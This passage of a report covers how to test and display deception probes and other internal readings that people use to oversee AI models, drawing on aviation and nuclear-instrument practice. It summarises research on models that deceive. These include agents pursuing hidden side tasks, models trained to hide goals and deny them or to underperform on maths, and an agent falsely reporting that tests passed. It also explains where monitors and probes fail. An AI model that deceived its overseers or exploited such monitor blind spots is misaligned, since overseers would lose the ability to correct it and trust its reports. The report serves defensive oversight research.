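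Research that the investigators reviewed suggests that people also miss audible alarms because a demanding task can use up the attention an alarm needs, and because they tend to favour what they see over what they hear when the two conflict. The investigators concluded that other crews could easily have failed to react to the first stall warning too. A person overseeing an AI model may face a similar conflict if a probe raises an alarm about a conversation that looks harmless.

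### Decisions on unfamiliar cases

An overseer might compensate for an invalid reading by noticing that a case is unusual. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people's performance relative to an AI model improves when cases are unlike the model's training data. In three tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identified a person's profession from a short biography.

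To create unfamiliar cases, the researchers trained the models only on older defendants and longer biographies, then tested them on defendants under 25 or 26 and on biographies shorter than 281 characters. The table shows the accuracy of the models and of people without AI help.

| Task | AI, familiar | People, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
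| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

For each task, the researchers recruited 1,296 online workers and divided them into six groups. Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no AI help. The others first saw training examples with explanations, and three of these groups also saw the AI's prediction while deciding. *Static* explanations highlighted the features or words that influenced the prediction. *Interactive* explanations let people change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and watch the prediction change. The display did not show whether a case was familiar.

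On familiar cases, people did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks, whatever help they had. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was generally smaller, but no group significantly outperformed the AI. In the two tasks about defendants, the AI was only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar cases, so people could match it without judging those cases well.

The gap can shrink even if people don't notice that a case is unfamiliar. For a question with two possible answers, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that a person accepts, and w the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts. The person's advantage over the AI is

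advantage = (1 − a)(1 − w) − a(1 − c)

The advantage is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI minus the share in which the person overrules a correct answer. In an invented example, someone accepts 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the advantage is 3% − 4.5%, or −1.5 percentage points. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50% and the person's acceptance rates stay the same, the advantage is 15% − 2.5%, or +12.5 points.

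In the pretrial task, Liu and colleagues found that people agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. They suggest that people may be better at recognising the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. However, the same difference appeared among people who never saw the AI's predictions and only happened to give the same answers, so it is weak evidence that people noticed when a case was beyond the AI's ability. In the profession task, the groups that saw the predictions agreed with wrong ones about as often on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones.

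The experiment also measured commission errors, meaning agreement with the AI's wrong predictions. On unfamiliar biographies, all three groups that saw the predictions made these errors more often than any of the three groups that did not. Showing the predictions still improved overall accuracy on familiar biographies, because the AI was right much more often than people were. The predictions help less as the AI's accuracy falls, and an overseer working outside the tested range does not know how far it has fallen.

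Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with static ones. Yet people in both tasks about defendants were more likely to call the AI's help useful when the explanations were interactive. In the pretrial task, people who used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions, and less likely to name previous convictions, which predicted the outcome better. An overseer's sense that a tool is helpful may therefore be a poor guide to whether it improves decisions.

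The result is notable because a review of 34 explanation systems, cited by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, found that interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding. They argue that experts should verify an AI system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of relying on explanations produced afterwards. An overseer can check a claim about the text of a conversation this way, but it is harder to check a claim about what a model intends.

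The explanations in these tests were also more accurate than they would be in many uses of interpretability tools. The AI models were linear, so the highlighted weights determined the prediction. An SAE label or a written description of an activation can be wrong about the model itself, which gives the overseer another error to detect.

### Calibrated scores

A score is *calibrated* if events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, people decided whether to approve loans. The study compared an uncalibrated model with a calibrated one and with versions that adjusted the probabilities for the way people perceive them.

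The adjustment comes from *prospect theory*, an account of how people judge risks. According to the theory, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If p is the displayed probability, the perceived probability is

perceived p = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71, a value from earlier work on people in the United States. With this value, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%, and a displayed 5% feels like about 11%. The method reverses this calculation, so it would display a true probability of 79% as about 90%.

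Calibration alone did not make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely. Calibration combined with the adjustment led to a significantly higher correlation between decisions and predictions than any of the alternatives. People's stated trust in the model did not differ between the versions, so asking overseers how much they trust a score may not show how they use it.

The test compared rain forecasts that differed only modestly in calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was about 9 percentage points before calibration and less than 1 point afterwards. People may not respond to a difference that small, but a score that is badly wrong outside its tested range could affect them much more.

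An overseer who follows a score more closely makes worse decisions if the score is invalid. The researchers calibrated and tested the rain model on random parts of the same dataset, so nothing in the setup would have made its probabilities unreliable. An overseer would also need to know when a displayed number has been adjusted to influence the viewer, because it no longer matches the measured error rate.

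### Telling people about a model's limits

Ventura and colleagues tested an indicator that is closer to a reading from inside a model. In their experiment, 418 people in the UK judged an AI system that classified pictures of skin lesions. For each of 15 cases, the display showed a melanoma score, a map of the image areas that influenced it, and a separate *reliability score* from 0 to 100. The system calculated the reliability score by comparing the image's activations at several layers of the classifier with those of similar training images. A low reliability score meant that the case was unlike the training data and that the prediction deserved caution, even if the melanoma score looked decisive.

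Some cases deliberately included conflicting indicators. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the highlighted area largely matched an expert's outline of the lesion, but the reliability score was 11. Overseers need to handle such conflicts, but everyone in the study saw the reliability score, so the results do not show whether it helped.

The researchers instead varied the introduction. One group saw no examples, and three others saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. After each case, people rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

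The researchers measured how far these ratings were from six measures of the system's real performance. The group that had learned about the limits differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four for estimated accuracy. General trust in the system showed no lasting effect after the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Whether the examples were confident or uncertain made no difference, and people's ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases.

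The set of cases people saw appeared to matter much more than the introduction. It explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of the 31% may be an artefact of how often the AI was right in each set. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% would match a set in which the AI is right 70% of the time and be 20 points too high for a set in which it is right half the time, without having learned anything from either. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Experience with real cases may help overseers, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than the 31% suggests.

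### Rules for a display

None of these experiments used readings from a language model's activations. Most participants were members of the public doing brief, unfamiliar tasks, while professional overseers would have more training and more responsibility for the result. The pilots had both, but an accident cannot show how they would have acted with a different display. The rules below are therefore based on research into other tools.

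| Rule | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show "outside tested range" separately from a low score | Silence had two meanings in the stall warning | Ventura and colleagues displayed a separate score but did not test its effect |
| Name what the tool measures, not what the overseer may infer from it | The valve light showed a signal, and the green square showed a plan | Accidents only |
| Identify the failed measurement before listing the consequences | The crew never saw that the computers had rejected the airspeeds | BEA recommendation, untested in its report |
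| Require a deliberate action before a withdrawn recommendation returns | The flight director's return made it more credible | BEA recommendation, untested in its report |
| Ask for the overseer's judgement before showing the score | People adopt wrong predictions that they can see | Earlier experiments, cited by Ventura and colleagues, found less over-reliance |
| Explain the tool's limits in advance | People may not discover them from a few cases | Small and inconsistent effects in one experiment |

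An invented example shows how much the first rule could help. Suppose 10,000 cases have quiet readings. Of these, 9,500 are inside the tested range and include one bad case, while 500 are outside it and include five. An overseer has time to check 500 cases. If the display shows all 10,000 as quiet, a random check finds 0.3 bad cases on average. If it correctly marks the 500 as outside the tested range, the overseer can check those and find five of the six bad cases.

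The benefit depends on the detector. The detector that flagged almost every harmless Swahili conversation in the MOOD tests would fill the separate category with false warnings, and overseers would probably start to ignore that category. The designers of the stall warning had a similar problem, since an alarm based on an invalid angle could be false, so they kept the warning silent when the angle was invalid. A third state on the display would avoid both a false alarm and false reassurance, but someone who may already be busy would still have to attend to it.

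For a probe, the second rule might mean replacing the label "deception" with "resembles replies written under instructions to deceive". The longer label makes clearer what a high score does and doesn't establish, but it takes longer to read. The Dakar controller's screen also shows that an accurate symbol can fail if it prompts no action.

The display should therefore link "outside tested range" to a specific next step that does not use the invalid reading. For example, the overseer could read the conversation directly or stop an agent until a second person has reviewed its actions. Air France had such a fallback for unreliable airspeed, but its pilots had practised it in a known simulator scenario, without the surprise and confusing messages of a real failure. The BEA recommended adding surprise to training, and overseers of AI systems may need similar practice before they can use a fallback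 under pressure.

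## Testing readings before the model is deployed

A developer can check a reading by deliberately creating abnormal conditions and comparing the reading with a known state. US nuclear regulators have long recommended similar tests for plant instruments. In tests on AI agents, some deception probes have worked well under conditions absent from their training data. But even a perfect result puts an upper limit on the error rate only for the kinds of conditions tested.

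### Instruments that work during an accident

Regulatory Guide 1.97 is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advice on the instruments reactor operators need during and after an accident. Its second revision, *Instrumentation for Light-Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants to Assess Plant and Environs Conditions* (1980), requires ranges wide enough to keep instruments on scale at all times. Plant designers had chosen some earlier ranges to suit the alarm settings, so an instrument could reach the end of its scale while an accident was still getting worse.

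The NRC therefore asked for some ranges that go far beyond the worst accident in the design calculations. In one common reactor type, the pressure gauge for the containment (the structure around the reactor) should read up to three times the design pressure if the containment is concrete and four times if it is steel. Instruments also have to be accurate over their whole range. Radiation monitors in the containment, for example, should be accurate to within a factor of two from 1 to 100,000 roentgens per hour.

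According to the NRC's *Item A-34*, a short history of the guide, industry representatives objected to the extended ranges in an earlier version because they worried that plants would have to monitor accidents beyond those they were designed to withstand. The NRC answered that operators need usable instruments even when conditions become far worse than the analysis assumed. After Three Mile Island, it chose ranges that explicitly covered such accidents. A notice in the Federal Register (2019) announced the guide's fifth revision.

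Several other recommendations for the most important instruments have close equivalents for AI models.

| Plant instrument | Reading from an AI model |
|---|---|
| Qualify the whole channel, from sensor to display | Test the score, the rule for combining tokens, the threshold and the display together |
| Measure the quantity directly, unless analysis shows that an indirect measurement is unambiguous | Check that a probe does not track something that merely accompanies its target |
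| Add an independent channel if disagreement between displays could mislead operators | Pair the probe with a check that does not use the same activations |
| Mark the instruments meant for accidents on the control panel | Show which readings someone has tested under abnormal conditions |
| Test and recalibrate periodically | Retest after each model update |

The extended range is harder to copy for a language model, because no single scale measures how unusual a conversation is. Pressure has such a scale, and the containment's burst pressure gives it a natural upper end. The NRC also didn't need a complete list of accidents, because very different accidents affect the same few quantities, such as temperature, pressure, water level and radiation. Nobody has an equally short list of quantities for a language model. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent is probably its actions, since most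 of the harm it can do has to pass through a command, a file or a message.

### A test procedure

A developer could adapt this approach in six steps:

1. State what the reading claims and its tested range.
2. Hold out whole kinds of condition, not random cases.
3. Induce failures whose true state is known.
4. Change the activation to see whether the reading tracks a cause.
5. Fix the threshold and the number of cases before the test.
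6. Retest after each model update.

A deception probe for a coding agent can serve as an example throughout. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built such probes for several large models. After each of the agent's actions, the system adds a question, such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", and fills in the answer itself, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The reading is the difference between the probe's scores:

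reading = score for "No" − score for "Yes"

A high reading means the denial looks more like a lie than the admission does. If something in the code raises both scores equally, subtracting one from the other cancels its effect.

The researchers tested the probes on two collections of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent's instructions included a side task that the user had not asked for. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly higher than those of the best language models that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976).

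### Stating the claim

Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect only statements that the model believes to be false, not an intention to deceive or true statements that mislead. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it when it has no incentive to lie, or the model needed it to do well in training.

For the coding agent, the developer's statement might look like this.

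| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A high reading means that the agent's denial contradicts what it believes |
| Not covered | Misleading but true statements, and mistakes the agent does not know about |
| Tested range | One model version, simulated coding tasks, instructed side tasks, sessions up to a stated length |
| Main assumption | The agent still represents what it did when it reaches the question |
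| Evidence against the claim | Low readings for false denials, or high readings for true ones |

The fourth row follows a proposal in Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026) that interpretability papers making causal claims should disclose their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the data would support the claim. Lin and Liu also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. A good score is not enough, because the proposed mechanism may only occur alongside the real cause. They cite work in which changing a model's activations along the expected direction altered its behaviour as predicted, but changing them along an unrelated direction did too.

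Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found that none had a dedicated section on these assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. They report the same absence in a second set of 30, but that result is weak because the people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. Because they also chose the first ten papers deliberately, neither count shows how common the omission is, though the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts.

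### Holding out whole kinds of condition

If the developer sets aside a random tenth of the agent's recorded steps for testing, neighbouring steps from the same run will end up in both the training and the test data. The test then shows how the probe performs on steps similar to those it was trained on. To learn how it performs under unfamiliar conditions, the developer has to hold out an entire kind of condition for the test, as Feng and colleagues did with seven kinds of failure in MOOD.

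The choice of which data to leave out of training determines what the test can show. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the answers, which stays the same when the subject changes.

The most important condition to hold out when testing a deception probe is probably deception that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this spontaneous deception with instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. In the instructed cases the model was told to deceive, while in the spontaneous cases it only had an incentive to.

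| Probe trained on | AUROC, instructed deception | AUROC, spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The 0.918 is the best result from several combinations of token positions, so it may be somewhat too high. A classifier that also classified the kind of deception transferred much worse. After training on instructed cases, it correctly labelled 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous cases but only 16.4% of fabrications and 39.3% of omissions.

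*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a far larger drop, from AUROCs of 0.90–1.00 on instructed deception to 0.53–0.72 on spontaneous deception. Detectors trained on the model's own replies did better on spontaneous deception than detectors trained on a fixed collection of replies. They scored 0.72 against 0.53 in a 70-billion-parameter model, and 0.61 against 0.54 in an 8-billion-parameter model. The fixed replies therefore explain part of the problem, but training on the model's own replies still did not produce a good detector.

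Hollinsworth and colleagues had more success with scripted data. Their probes worked on the monitored agents' own runs, even though most of the models behind those agents had written none of the 163,016 training transcripts. The variety of the data may explain this. The transcripts came from 28 families of situations, and results on SHADE-Arena were still improving when the researchers used the full set.

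However, the models in those runs were instructed to do the side tasks. Better evidence about spontaneous lies comes from 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the test easier.

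For the coding agent, the developer could hold out every run with a broken tool, every session over a certain length and every case of spontaneous deception, and report a separate result for each category.

### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

A developer might be able to predict whether a probe will transfer between tasks by comparing probe directions, without running every test. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared the directions of probes trained on different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned.

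*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses a better measure. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, then

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ ÷ √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The difference comes from directions in which the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two activation entries they read vary independently, with variances of 9 and 0.01. The second entry barely affects either score, so the probes largely agree. The new measure is 0.98, whereas the ordinary cosine is −0.8, which wrongly suggests that they disagree.

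The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success is not surprising. If the second probe ranks the new cases well and the first gives nearly the same scores, the first must rank them well too. But the developer needs labelled cases from the new condition to train the second probe, and could use those cases to test the first probe directly. The measure helps explain why a transfer failed, but it cannot replace testing the first probe directly.

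### Inducing failures whose true state is known

Testers can easily establish the truth when they instruct a model to pursue a hidden task, but the probe may then detect the instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used methods that avoid this problem. In one, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer and collected replies in which the model followed the hint and replies in which it didn't. Both kinds of reply had the same prompt, so a probe could not use the prompt to distinguish them. The best probes were nearly perfect on most models, but on the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, so was a simple comparison of how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" to a follow-up question. Probes should therefore be required to outperform simple methods like this one.

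Another method uses *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known fault. The team tested eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes separated false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 for five versions, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The AUROC was 0.63 for the eighth, which was trained to underperform at maths.

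The researchers argue that this eighth model may not believe that it has the goal. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may be right, but a developer who reinterprets the labels after a bad result can explain away any failure, so developers should decide before the test what counts as evidence of belief.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers but behaved normally with free users. When enterprise customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, at a false positive rate of 2%. When free users asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when serving free users. A developer who tested the model only as a free user would have seen the probe flag almost nothing.

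The developer could break the program the coding agent uses to run tests, without telling the agent how to report the failure. If the agent sees the error message and still claims that all tests passed, the transcript proves the claim is false, and nobody told the agent to lie.

### Changing the activation

A probe can pass all these tests by detecting something that merely accompanies deception, as in aliasing. To check for this, a developer can alter part of an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading implies.

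Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether parts of the activation that cause an answer also give more reliable readings under distribution shift. In one of their five tasks, a model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two limits. The researchers first locate the part of the activation that holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copy this part from a new question into the model's runs on k familiar questions, then calculate

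score = [P₁(y) + P₂(y) + … + Pₖ(y)] ÷ k

Here y is the model's answer to the new question, and Pᵢ(y) is the probability of that answer in familiar run i after the copying. A high score means the copied part determines the answer regardless of the other details, so the model is probably solving the problem in the usual way. This method improved average AUROC for predicting correct answers by 13.84% over earlier methods, and the advantage was clearest under shifts such as a change of currency symbol.

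The experiment supports using causes where researchers know them, but it covered tasks with definite answers and mechanisms that earlier work had already identified. Researchers have no comparable mechanism for deception by a coding agent.

Steering experiments are easier to run, but they need a control. Luikham pushed Llama's activations away from deception in scenarios where the model had spontaneously fabricated something. A direction derived from instructed deception made 96.55% of the replies honest, and one derived from spontaneous deception made 86.2% honest. Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest. Without that control, a developer might conclude that a useless direction had made about a third of the replies honest. The sample was small, and the first two percentages would fit 28 and 25 replies out of 29.

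A successful intervention at one place in the model doesn't show that a probe works there. Luikham's best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. In the coding example, the developer could copy activations from an honest run into a run with a side task and check whether both the reading and the agent's answer change. Copying activations between two honest runs would be the control.

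### Putting limits on an intervention result

Researchers often stop such experiments when the result looks good, or add cases where they suspect a weakness. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical method that allows for both and tests it on small models. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and scores each test between 0 and 1. If n is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

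√[ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n]

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this takes 738 tests. A researcher who wants to check the result after every test needs a wider margin, which in the simplest version is about 11 points after 738 tests. A more elaborate version cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in the experiments.

The method also lets a researcher test likely failures more often without distorting the average. Suppose one kind of intervention makes up 1% of the declared tests but 50.5% of those actually run. Each of its results gets a weight of 1 ÷ 50.5, or about 0.02, and each of the others gets 99 ÷ 49.5, or 2. The weighted average still estimates the result for the declared mix, but not for any other mix, so results from swapping 10% of a model's internal variables are weak evidence about swapping half of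 them.

### Certifying explanations separately

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for testing more than a system's outputs. The argument can be adapted to the coding agent by comparing two models. One uses x, the ordinary contents of the task, to decide whether to insert a security flaw. The other uses x + 5v, where v is 1 if the code mentions a particular client and 0 otherwise. If v is 0 in every test, the two models have identical outputs, accuracy and calibration in testing, but they can behave differently once the client appears.

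No statistic based only on the tested inputs and outputs can tell these models apart. Shakhovska and colleagues therefore propose certifying predictions and explanations separately. For the explanation, they measure how sensitive a model's decision is to each input and compare the result with a trusted reference. They prove only that such pairs of models exist and do not claim that the pairs are common. They run experiments on several kinds of model but do not validate a deception probe for an agent.

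The paper lists monitors that read activations among the methods that can escape this limit. In this example, though, a probe would not help before deployment. If the two models differ only in the weight on v, their activations are also identical in every test where v is 0. The developer would have to examine the weights, measure the sensitivity to v, or include a test that mentions the client.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

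The developer should choose the threshold on separate cases and then freeze it, along with the probe's layer, the follow-up question and the rule for combining scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold on the test data, so that 1% of harmless steps exceeded it. The comparison between detectors is still informative because they were all treated the same way. On the largest Qwen model, one probe's recall on steps after a side task had begun was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a language model's. But an operator with a fixed threshold could get a different recall and false positive rate.

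The researchers also used a more specific question on BashArena because long runs caused false alarms without it. An operator would not know in advance that a new condition needed a different question. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per step may be too high, because the alarms add up over a long task.

The number of bad cases limits what a test can show about misses. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who sees no misses in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

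| Independent bad cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the kind of condition that the developer sampled. Three hundred instructed side tasks say nothing definite about spontaneous deception.

Cases from the same scenario are rarely independent. If n cases come in groups of c, and cases within a group have a correlation of r, they are worth roughly

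n ÷ [1 + (c − 1) × r]

independent cases. With 300 cases in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, this is about 62, and the upper limit with no misses rises from 1% to almost 5%. The SHADE-Arena test had 700 runs but only 14 scenarios. Even if a probe worked in all 14, and they were a random sample, it could still fail in up to 19% of similar scenarios.

Wrong labels also matter at this level of precision. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong. At that rate, 300 test cases would include about two wrong labels, so someone should check by hand every apparent miss and a sample of the apparent successes.

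### Retesting after an update

Duan's results showed that fine-tuning can make an old probe less accurate and that training a new probe usually restores the accuracy. The new probe may still transfer less well than the old one did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares Llama models before and after chat training, with new probes for each version. The probes were trained on several types of true and false statement, then tested on lies that please the user. After chat training, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. After retraining a probe, the developer therefore needs to repeat the held-out tests as well as the ordinary ones.

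Changes to the software around a model can also affect how well probes work. Some models' standard chat formats delete earlier reasoning from the conversation, while others keep it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried keeping the reasoning on two families of models in the test with misleading hints, and every probe's AUROC rose on both. A developer who later deleted the reasoning to save memory could make the probe worse without changing the model's weights.

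For the coding agent, the developer can first run saved transcripts through the new version, which takes little compute and shows whether the scores have shifted. New runs are also necessary, because the updated agent may misbehave in ways the saved transcripts do not contain.

### Testing the overseer

The NRC's qualification covers the channel from the sensor to the display, so it leaves out the person reading it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test for that person. It measures how well people do a task before the AI's help becomes unreliable, then follows their performance afterwards. If q₀ is the performance beforehand and q(t) the performance at time t, the average loss is

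loss = average of [1 − q(t) ÷ q₀], with any negative values set to 0

Suppose an overseer catches 80% of harmful code changes while the probe works. The developer then makes the probe miss them, and over three equal periods the overseer catches 40%, 60% and 80%. Relative to the original 80%, the losses are 50%, 25% and 0%, an average of 25%. The losses by period show that the overseer recovered, which the average alone would hide.

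A second version of the test suits occasional failures. The overseer judges a code change, sees the probe's reading, and judges again. The developer then compares the accuracy of the two judgements on cases where the reading is wrong. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, the wrong readings have lowered it by 15 percentage points. The developer also has to include correct readings, because an overseer who ignores every reading would look resilient if tested only on wrong ones.

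Liu applied the measures to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In a chess task, performance fell sharply when the AI's advice got worse, then partly recovered. In a study of judging art, people who coped better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A tutorial on logical reasoning improved how well people judged their own performance but not their results under the challenge. A developer therefore cannot assume that overseers who judge their own performance better will catch more failures. The measures work on real data, but the test for overseers of a probe is still only a proposal.

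### Failures that nobody foresaw

The most dangerous failure may be one that nobody thought to test for. Developers can partly address this by testing a probe on held-out conditions, which are absent from its training data. If the probe fails on several of them, the developer has good reason not to trust it on a new one, while success shows that this way of building a probe can carry over to some new conditions.

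That success does not give an error rate for unforeseen failures. Suppose a probe works on all seven kinds of failure that a developer held out. Even if the seven were a random sample of all possible kinds, the probe could still fail on up to 35% of all kinds, by the same calculation as before. The seven are not a random sample, because people chose them from failures they already knew about. Each held-out kind also becomes less useful as a test once the developer uses its results to improve the probe.

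Developers can supplement other tests with one modeled on the NRC's extended ranges. Some abnormal conditions can be measured on a scale, such as the length of a session or the number of failed steps in a row. A developer can push each of these well past anything expected in use and record where the reading becomes unreliable. The overseer then at least knows those limits, although an entirely new kind of failure may not lie on any of the scales.

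### How long a test result stays valid

A test result also needs an expiry date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses expiry dates for a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers took about four person-months to review the argument, with little input from the company.

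The reviewers recommend that a developer state and justify how long a safety case remains valid. Google DeepMind's approach assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test would also stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers objected that developers are trying to improve some of the relevant abilities, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because these abilities make products more useful. They also want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

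For the coding agent's probe, the developer could set an expiry date for the test result and list events that would invalidate it sooner. These would include new model weights, a change in the chat format, sessions longer than any in the test, and even one confirmed deception of a kind the tests had not included, if the probe's reading stayed low during it. After any of these, the display should mark the probe's readings as untested until the developer has repeated the relevant steps.
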